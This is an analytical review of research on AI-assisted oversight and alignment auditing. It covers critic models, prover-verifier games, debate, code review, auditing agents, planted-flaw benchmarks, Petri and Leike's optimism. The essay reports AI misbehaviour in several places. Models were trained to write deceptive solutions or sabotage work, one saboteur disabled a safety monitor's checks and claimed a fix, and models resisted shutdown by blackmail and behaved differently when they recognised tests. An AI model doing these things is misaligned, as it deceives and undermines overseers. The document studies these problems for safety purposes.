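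The heise online article *CriticGPT* overstated the result further, reporting that people who code with both systems perform "60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT. This mistakes a preference rate for a performance gain and reviewing code for writing it. The Decoder ran a headline about AI critics as "the key to safe alignment", while OpenAI had called the work "a step". MIT professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell was more measured, telling Wired that the tool "might be a stepping stone" to more effective feedback, according to MIT News.

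McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people reach the right verdict, and the results were "broadly negative". Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them.

The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had taken many samples from ChatGPT to find problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so a better one might have helped. Still, this was the paper's most direct test of whether assistance makes human labels more accurate, which is the project's purpose. The result is in an appendix, like the most discouraging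 experiment in the weak-to-strong paper. In its post, OpenAI does not mention the result, but it does warn that even an expert with a model's help may fail on extremely complex tasks.

The ideal test would be to train one coding model on assisted labels and another on unassisted labels, then compare the code they write. McAleese and colleagues said this was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models, and acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

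### A game between a prover and a verifier

A critic helps people check an answer that a model has already written. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the answer itself easier to check, a property they call legibility.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that ordinary training can make a model's solutions harder to check. When OpenAI rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for getting the right answers to grade-school maths problems, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds for each solution became slower at judging them and made "nearly twice as many errors".

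The remedy is a game between a large model, called the prover, and a verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round of the game has three stages.

1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. In the opening round, all of these solutions come from the prover's starting version.
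2. They train the prover, telling it before each problem to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting versions, and begin the next round.

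In the most successful version of the reward, a solution's correctness counts only if the solution is persuasive enough. If its score is below the average for its batch, the prover receives −1 whether or not the solution is correct. If the score is 2 points above average, the prover receives +2 if its role calls for that kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and −2 if it doesn't.

The verifier learns to reject the tricks of earlier rounds, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. This mistake is easier to miss because all the arithmetic is correct.

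Kirchner and colleagues define success by two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could write. They prove that in an idealised game, where the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover responds, the players are in equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Real language models do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiments could only test for approximate success.

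### What legibility cost

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and contractors judged its solutions more quickly and correctly. By the end, they could check its work about as well as the starting model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as when the researchers rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

They suggest developers could reduce the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem using any method and training another to rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes this approach, with a "translator" that turns a fixed solver's work into a checkable form.

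Contractors, however, became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. This finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, a warning that OpenAI's post omits. The paper defines outputs as legible to people if they accept the correct ones and "can't be fooled by similar-looking incorrect outputs", so if the finding is right, the training met only the first condition. Unlike the verifier, the contractors were not trained on each round's deceptive solutions. The helpful and sneaky provers are also a single model with different instructions, so the model that learned to write clear solutions had learned to write convincing wrong ones too.

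The verifier did become harder to fool. After the first round, none of the separately trained attackers could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within the time allowed. By later rounds, they also failed against an even smaller verifier. Kirchner and colleagues add that their attacks were far from complete.

The method also seemed to need the right gap in ability between prover and verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poorly chosen settings may explain both failures. But the researchers also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, which would be a serious problem if people were far less capable than the system they supervised.

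OpenAI claims in its post that the method relies less on human judgements of legibility, and that this "autonomy" matters for aligning superintelligent systems "without direct human oversight". In the next sentence, OpenAI acknowledges that the experiment used one dataset and still needed correct answers. The need for correct answers is an important qualification, because they determined the rewards at every stage, and without them the researchers could not have told a helpful solution from a sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they did not test this.

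According to the paper, a legible solution lets the reader check whether the answer is right but needn't reveal how the model found it. A translator that rewrites the model's solution in legible form would make this separation explicit. VentureBeat, however, described the work as a way of looking into the "black box" of how models reach their answers.

In both 2024 experiments, the checkers were competent at the task. The contractors could program, and the mathematics was at grade-school level, difficult mainly because the checkers had only 45 seconds. Both papers are good evidence for claim 1, that AI helps on a task people can score, but neither shows that people can rely on critics or legible solutions when they can't work out the answer themselves, as claim 2 requires.

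### A debate about a story the judge has not read

A debate experiment published earlier in 2024 came closer to claim 2. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not see. Two copies of a language model, both with the full text, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A software tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single model, called a consultant, that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

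| Help available | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human judges did almost as well as people who had read the story, who scored 89% on the same hard questions in earlier work. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and submit the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, because consultants improved most at defending wrong answers.

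Khan and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's methods, which have no opponent to challenge a misleading argument. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that contractors would rate highly, with nobody arguing the other side. Kirchner and colleagues compare their design to consultancy because their contractors saw one solution at a time. The sneaky prover appeared to succeed with contractors, as one would expect from Khan and colleagues' result.

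The debate result has limits. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the story, whereas a superhuman model would also reason better. The quotation tool also supplied a source of truth. Without it, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The models had already had training that tends to make them honest, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would work with deceptive ones. Human judges most often chose wrongly because the debater with the right answer had argued badly.

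### Is checking easier than doing?

The 2024 experiments give only qualified support to the premise that evaluation is easier than generation. Contractors missed many bugs in short programs, and McAleese and colleagues conclude that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. Confirming a specific criticism does seem easier for people than finding the flaw themselves. But the contractors agreed with one another most when they had a description of the bug to compare the criticism with. On the competition problems they had no such description, and critiques didn't help.

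Kirchner and colleagues found that a model's solution to the same school problem can be easy to check or nearly unreadable, depending on what developers rewarded. Training can therefore make evaluation harder even if the tasks stay the same.

For some tasks there may be no easier question to ask. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of judging a plan to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions. Answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

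The most useful later evidence comes from code review in everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. They write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which both helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

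OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss slightly more bugs so that its warnings would be more reliable, because developers ignore a tool that bothers them too often. The team weighs each warning by its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a warning takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A warning that is 80% likely to be right saves 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes on average. One that is 20% likely to be right saves 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should not give it. This rule is sensible for ordinary bugs, but missing a rare act of sabotage could be a disaster, so even a warning that is unlikely to be right might be worth giving. Trębacz and colleagues prefer more sensitive checkers for use in training, and they let developers adjust the balance between missed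 bugs and false alarms.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. This is good evidence that AI review is useful in real work, which the CriticGPT experiments could only suggest. OpenAI also reports that developers had to fix bugs less often after accepting a change, but gives no figure.

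Trębacz and colleagues tested the premise directly by varying how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. This suggests that checking code can take much less computation than writing it. However, as the researchers reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. This matters because AI-written code most needs checking as models take over more of the programming.

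The test could measure only known problems, so it could not count bugs that both the reviewer and the human developers had missed, which are the ones that matter for claim 2. The reviewer and the code's author are also the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and the model might learn to write code that gets past its own checks. OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing how often the reviewer finds real problems in AI-written and human-written code. It has seen no serious decline so far, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement". If the model had learned to write bugs that the reviewer misses, those bugs would produce no comments and so would not appear in the comparison.

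## 2025 to early 2026: Auditing agents tested on models with planted flaws

When an audit of a whole model finds no hidden goals or unwanted behaviour, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. OpenAI had the same difficulty in testing its code reviewer and dealt with it by planting bugs in programs. Anthropic's researchers similarly planted flaws in models. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a known flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

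By July 2025 some of the auditors were AI agents. Their work is closer to research than labelling neurons or reviewing code is, because an auditor has to guess what might be wrong with a model, devise a way to check, and drop the guess if the check doesn't support it. The experiments are therefore relevant to claim 3, that AI can do alignment research, as well as to claims 1 and 2.

### A hidden goal that people looked for first

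Four human teams played the game in March 2025. Their target, as Anthropic later described it, was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The researchers had trained the model to do whatever reward models score highly, including things mistakenly given high scores, and not to admit it. This motive lay behind all the habits, and a team had to name it to win. Three of the four teams did. Techzine's *Anthropic unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* lists their methods as interpreting the model's activations, manipulating prompts and analysing its training data.

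Sam Marks, one of the researchers, assesses this test in the essay *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Marks likes that the model can state its goal but doesn't, and that some of its bad behaviour follows from the goal without direct training. But the training data included documents that more or less explain the goal, so an auditor who finds one of them has most of the answer. Making the model also took 8 to 12 person-months of work, and a person can attempt the audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh any number of times, which lets researchers measure a success rate and see which tools raise it.

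In December 2025 Anthropic released an open version of the model used in the game, built on Llama, and reported that simple methods using only the model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover its objective.

### Three agents with different tasks

Anthropic's July 2025 work introduced three auditing agents and tested each in its own way.

| Agent | What it starts with | What counts as success | Result |
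|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The model from the March game, with chat, a search of the training data and interpretability tools | Naming the hidden goal | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooling |
| Evaluation builder | A written description of one behaviour | Building a test that separates a model with the behaviour from one without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teamer | A model with one of ten unwanted behaviours, which the agent isn't told | Bringing out the behaviour in conversation | 7 of 10 behaviours |

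The investigator has the hardest task and works most like a researcher. In one example, an interpretability tool's output led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to finding the planted goal. The search probably helped partly because the data contained documents describing that goal. Developers can also search a real model's training data, but they can't expect it to describe the model's flaw.

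The evaluation builder designs a test, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. According to VentureBeat, the researchers made ten test models by instructing each to show a particular behaviour, and ran the agent five times on each, so 88% means it succeeded in 44 of 50 runs. The agent had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research, and with one that is hard to trigger, writing code that only passes the known tests.

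A person gives this agent a description of the behaviour (Boyer, 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*), so the agent doesn't have to discover what is wrong. Marks writes that forming the right hypothesis is almost all the work in an audit, so the 88% measures skill at the easier part. Separating two models is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If an instruction to flatter the user also made a model's answers longer, a test that actually measured length would separate the models too.

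The red-teamer holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, and a person reviews the most suspicious ones. Its score of 7 out of 10 counts the behaviours found and leaves out how many harmless transcripts someone had to read. VentureBeat reports that this agent struggled with the same kinds of behaviour as the evaluation builder did. This pattern is worrying for automated alignment research, because a model that does deliberately poor research, or writes code to satisfy the tests, is the wrong model to do that work.

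### Ten investigators and one answer

A single investigator tended to stick with an early idea. The researchers therefore had an outer agent combine the findings of many separate investigations, and the success rate rose from 13% to 42%. Using ten investigators costs at least ten times as much as using one, for about three times the success rate.

The gain is smaller than it could have been. If ten independent runs each succeed 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of them finds the goal is

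1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

VentureBeat gives the single-run success rate as 10–13%, and even at 10%, the chance that at least one of the pooled runs found the right answer is still 65%. If the pooled runs were like the single ones, the outer agent often had the right answer among its reports but failed to pick it out.

The 13% is the success rate of a single investigation, while the 42% is the success rate of a pooled procedure that includes choosing between conflicting reports. Both come from repeated attempts at one puzzle about one model, so neither is the share of hidden flaws that an audit would find. They also do not measure how often the agent would report a hidden goal in a model that has none, which a developer would need to know to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

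The researchers had only one game of this kind, so they developed the investigator agent on the same model they used to test it. Marks calls this "obviously a massive no-no", though the team took some measures against overfitting. A researcher who knows the answer may unintentionally write instructions that steer the agent toward it.

### The announcement and the press

Anthropic's research post gave the investigator's success rates as 13% without pooling and 42% with it. It also disclosed the problem with testing, and said that planted behaviours might not resemble those of real models and that a person had to review the red-teamer's many transcripts. The announcement thread was shorter and more positive. It reported that the agent won 42% of the time and that the agents "consistently" built working evaluations, but omitted the 13% rate, the need for pooling and the post's other caveats.

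Trade press coverage varied in accuracy. VentureBeat reported both rates and the behaviours the agents missed. AI News, in an article that TAO Daily reposted as *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit models for safety*, explained that the 42% came from pooling ten investigators. But it credited "the system's genius" for the improvement and wrote that the other two agents "passed with flying colours", although one of them had missed three of ten behaviours. Techzine misreported the figure, writing that the method could expose "up to 42 percent of hidden behavioral characteristics", which would be a detection rate across many flaws that the experiment did not measure.

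### AuditBench: 56 models to investigate

To test auditing on more than one planted flaw, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. There is one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two methods of planting them and two methods of training the model not to admit them. The behaviours include constant flattery, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

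Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Models trained on documents at first admitted the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts. In their announcement, they report that this fell to about 2% after the more effective of two methods for reducing such admissions.

The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because a developer given ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

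| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue outside the chat format, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages that the target writes as if it were the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings that the target's answers must begin with, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's open-source red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
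| Answers from the target after researchers adjusted its activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not help without the helper model, with scores of 34.5–35.0%. Agents mostly ignored them. For example, in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The helper model writes varied prompts and runs them all, so the investigator only has to read the results.

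Interpretability tools helped in some cases. In one version of the test, an agent limited to ordinary conversation identified a model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which concerned AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. But scaffolded conversation tools did as well or better, and no interpretability tool came close to the best of these conversation tools when results were averaged over all the models.

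Sheshadri and colleagues call the larger pattern, in which tools that reveal good evidence often don't help the agent reach the right answer, a *tool-to-agent gap*. In one case, the transcripts showed a model becoming more and more peppy as a conversation went on, and the agent misread this as flattery. Agents with the honesty tool wasted time on false leads because the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that checking a hypothesis was easy and coming up with the right one was hard. This fits Leike's premise that evaluation is easier than generation, but only for audits that find something, because a clean report contains no diagnosis to check.

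AuditBench is good evidence for claim 1, that AI helps on a task people can score. It also offers some evidence for claim 3, because the agents chose their own questions and followed up on the answers, although people had built the tools and defined the task. The overall average obscures large differences between types of model. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, agents did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary conversation alone, and no tool raised their success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most of these tools would have looked useful on a benchmark made only of the easiest type.

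Planted flaws are a less certain ground truth than an answer key because planting them doesn't always work well, so some failures may not be the auditor's fault. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test, announced in advance, to 13 smaller models from the same project. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the model it was built from. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

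### A person and an agent find three saboteurs

In January 2026, Anthropic ran a test closer to the audit it performs before releasing a model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work. They trained three models to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage from an audit. Two other models had no sabotage training.

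An automated agent tested all five models, using about 700 different starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide from the results which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. The evidence for his verdicts was also strong. In one transcript, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled its checks and reported that the problem was fixed.

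Without Bowman, the agent surfaced only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but for two of the models it left this out of the overall report, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Many other transcripts showed milder misbehaviour, which made the serious cases hard to spot. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As with the pooled investigators, the system had the evidence but failed to identify it as important.

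The human auditor was therefore essential in this experiment, but may not be in every audit. The two benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models do, and Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. Other features made the test easier than a real audit. The saboteurs sometimes misbehaved in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. Bowman also knew to look for sabotage, so there was no need to come up with a hypothesis, which Marks considers most of the work.

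Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. The result supports this conclusion only for overt sabotage.

### From open flaws to concealed ones

Treutlein and colleagues expect auditing to be much harder when a model's sabotage looks like honest mistakes than when it is open, because no single transcript would be incriminating. An auditor might have to measure whether the model's work is worse on average than it should be, and the researchers have not seen their current agents do this effectively.

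AuditBench comes closer to testing concealment, because its models don't readily admit their flaws. The drop from 51.3% to 22.2% shows how much the type of training matters, though the researchers also changed how they planted the behaviour between the two conditions. Even the hardest models still show the behaviour in suitable situations and do not suppress it whenever someone might be watching.

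*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models are easier to audit when they readily disclose their flaws. It measured how readily models with planted biases in clinical tasks stated those biases. This correlated at 0.79 with the success of an auditing agent that could only talk to the model. An auditor's score on a set of planted flaws therefore depends heavily on how readily the models disclose them, and a model with a reason to hide its goal would presumably be among the least likely to do so.

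One commenter on Marks's essay thought that simply provoking current models works very well because they are so bad at keeping secrets, but did not expect it to work on the future systems the commenter worried about most. Another would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if the same audit had found every planted problem, because a capable system might exploit whatever blind spots the auditors had left. To answer that objection, researchers would have to show that the audit still works on models that are much better at concealment, not just on more planted flaws of the same kind.

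### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may also be easier to find because of how researchers plant them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 finetuned models with the originals, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The differences in activations often revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, the top readings included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

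Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting that happens when training examples all share one subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the planted behaviour less well. A flaw that emerges during a company's ordinary training might leave no such trace, because that training covers a vast range of material.

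This objection is strongest against tools that compare a model with its earlier version. The AuditBench agents had no such tools, and their interpretability tools helped little even with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues still acknowledge that the AuditBench models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

Marks argues that researchers can measure what an audit misses only when the flaws are planted. When Anthropic used the red-teamer on Claude 4, the agent found behaviour that nobody had planted, including a tendency of some conversations to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Such discoveries show that agents can find real quirks, but nobody can calculate what share they found without a complete list of the model's quirks. When researchers plant a flaw, they know at least one quirk that the agent should find.

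Marks wants the field to judge auditing tools by how much they raise an agent's success on standard tests. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science comes from new ways of understanding a problem, which a score chosen in advance cannot capture, and that a bad measure is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought this one could become a good one. The answer depends on whether the planted flaws resemble real ones. If they don't, better scores could lead researchers toward tools that work only on planted flaws.

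Marks largely shares the critics' concern on that point, writing that it would "be pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted flaws. Marks proposes testing agents on models that companies have already released, using the problems discovered after release as the answer key. The suggested examples are reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. An agent that found these problems without being told about them would show that its skill extends to flaws nobody planted. The answer key would still contain only the problems that users or developers had noticed.

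## October 2025 to January 2026: Audit scores as evidence that released models are aligned

Developers also run auditing agents on models they are about to release, where there are no known correct answers to check the agents' findings against. They score the results and compare one model with the next. By January 2026, Jan Leike, who now led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was citing such scores as a main reason to think an automated alignment researcher was in sight.

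### How Petri runs a scenario

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source version of its auditing tool. The user picks a *target* model to test. An *auditor* model plays everyone else in the scenario and invents the documents and software the target sees. A *judge* model then scores the transcript.

The researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain English a situation to explore. One of Anthropic's scenarios concerned whistleblowing, in which a model finds evidence of wrongdoing at work and reports it without permission. Such an audit might run as follows.

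1. The auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes a system prompt that makes the target an autonomous agent at a fictional company, and it invents tools for reading files and sending email.
2. It gives the target a routine job, such as summarising some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
3. When the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. Deep in the pile it puts evidence that the company is breaking the law.
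4. If the target emails a regulator, nothing leaves the simulation. The auditor reports that the message went out and carries on. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
5. The judge scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying cases.

Because each run takes little human effort, researchers can change one detail at a time. On the whistleblowing scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. Scores dropped sharply when the system prompt gave the target model less freedom to act. They also dropped when the company's leaders were not complicit, but usually by less. Some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that these models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm.

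The first public results covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Average scores for overall misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.44 for the worst model. Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5 the lowest-risk frontier model, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but described the evaluation as "very provisional".

### Leike's case for optimism

Leike's January essay, *Alignment is not solved*, is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". It first describes how the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models were willing to blackmail people in tests to prevent their own shutdown. In early 2025 Leike was nervous enough about this to write a memo inside Anthropic, which he now writes "didn't age well".

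His main evidence is automated auditing, which he calls "very imperfect" but "the best alignment metric we have to date". By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models of that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, with GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. Other tests and users' impressions also suggested that alignment had improved.

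Leike was most impressed by how little it took to reduce *agentic misalignment*, Anthropic's name for cases like the blackmail, in which a model pursues its own ends against instructions. His colleagues made some training examples, some prompts for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data for the reward model. The rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

Leike's core argument is that if developers can keep each new model aligned with modest effort, and each new model does a little more of the research, then the automated researcher will arrive gradually and safeguards can keep pace. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts. It had passed the team's interview on research brainstorming since Sonnet 3.7. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said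 they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Only the interview tests anything like choosing what to study. The other facts are impressive but concern engineering, which Leike had always expected AI to take over.

Leike says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what current models produce. Once they can't, developers would have to improve a model by raising its score on a test that they could neither inspect nor fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. He counts automated alignment research among those tasks, though he thinks researchers can already measure progress in many parts of it. He proposes leaving the hard problem to a model, so people would only need to build one that is as good as they are at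 alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

### What a lower score can mean

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each target on 181 seeds with two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and newer models mostly beat older ones, so the improvement doesn't depend on Claude grading Claude. People can also read any transcript and judge whether the model misbehaved, so they can check the AI's help on this task (claim 1).

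The step from those transcripts to "the model is aligned" is much harder to check. A model that misbehaves in 20 of 100 scenarios has an average of 0.20. Adding 100 scenarios that offer no temptation would lower its average to 0.10 without any change in the model. For this reason, Anthropic says the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other. Nobody can convert them into a rate of misbehaviour in real use, and success at finding planted flaws doesn't provide that rate either. The audits can also miss rare failures. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have less than a 4% chance of appearing in a model's 362 transcripts.

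A comparison between models can also mislead if developers have trained the newer one on situations like those in the test. Leike says that audit results guide Anthropic's training, which is a sensible way to use them but makes the scores less independent as evidence. In the blackmail tests, for example, the simple fixes worked on the behaviour they targeted, but other misbehaviour remained. In July 2026, after substantial progress on those tests, Anthropic described new ways in which agents went wrong in simulations, including altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

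Scores also depend on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether Petri's auditor did better with extra material. In some cases the auditor brought out less misbehaviour when it was given a codebase, and past transcripts of the target made no convincing difference. A developer who saw only the lower score might attribute it to the model rather than the auditor.

A commenter on Leike's essay raised the more general worry that closely related models would make the same mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Using judges from three companies partly addresses this, but it can't help with a mistake that all three make.

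### Models that recognise a test

An audit is also misleading if the target behaves well because it has recognised the audit. Anthropic had this problem with its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report that Anthropic published with the model in October. Anthropic declined to give full results for these scenarios because Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5 before it, often said that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model recognised the tests even when it did not say so, and wrote of the suite that "we do not trust it to be representative" of real extreme situations. Three months later, Leike reported that the rate on these tests had been near zero since Sonnet 4.5.

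Leike replies that test awareness matters, but that its effect is much smaller than the progress. His team estimated the effect by examining the models' internals. For Opus 4.5, they also found and removed a training dataset that was causing a lot of test awareness. The finished model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, reducing it should have exposed more. This is decent evidence for Leike's view, although something else in training could have improved the model's behaviour at the same time. Leike adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

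Petri 2.0 gives him some further support. The researchers rewrote the seeds to be more believable and added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible moves back for a rewrite. Together, the changes cut by a median of 47.3% the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test, and misaligned behaviour hardly changed for most targets. But the researchers counted awareness only when the models stated it. Some targets also missed the temptation because the new scenarios hid it so well. Missing temptations would reduce misaligned behaviour, while behaving well for show less often would increase it, so a flat result could conceal both effects.

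Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which, according to Anthropic, can run a test with the target's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI developer would control it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further than Dish by starting each audit from a transcript of a real coding session, because an auditor that has to invent everything tends to produce contrived scenes and inconsistencies.

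### The problems that current models don't pose

Two months before Leike's essay, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger accepts most of what the scores suggest and calls current models "pretty well aligned", but he argues that this is little evidence about the difficulties that first made people worry.

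One of those is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers, who then have no ground truth to check it against. Hubinger thinks developers have not encountered this problem at all. Long transcripts are tedious to read, and AI help speeds up the reading, but a person could still understand them.

Another problem is ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have so far faced an easy form of this problem, because misaligned models have written out their bad intentions in their reasoning and invented scenarios have been enough to provoke them. Hubinger expects later models to hide misalignment better, partly because they will be more capable. He also argues that greater capability changes which characters training selects. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so training favours simpler characters,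 such as the scheming robots of fiction. A more capable model can play a superintelligent AI well enough for training to favour that character, and a misaligned version would be much harder to catch than a robot that blackmails people.

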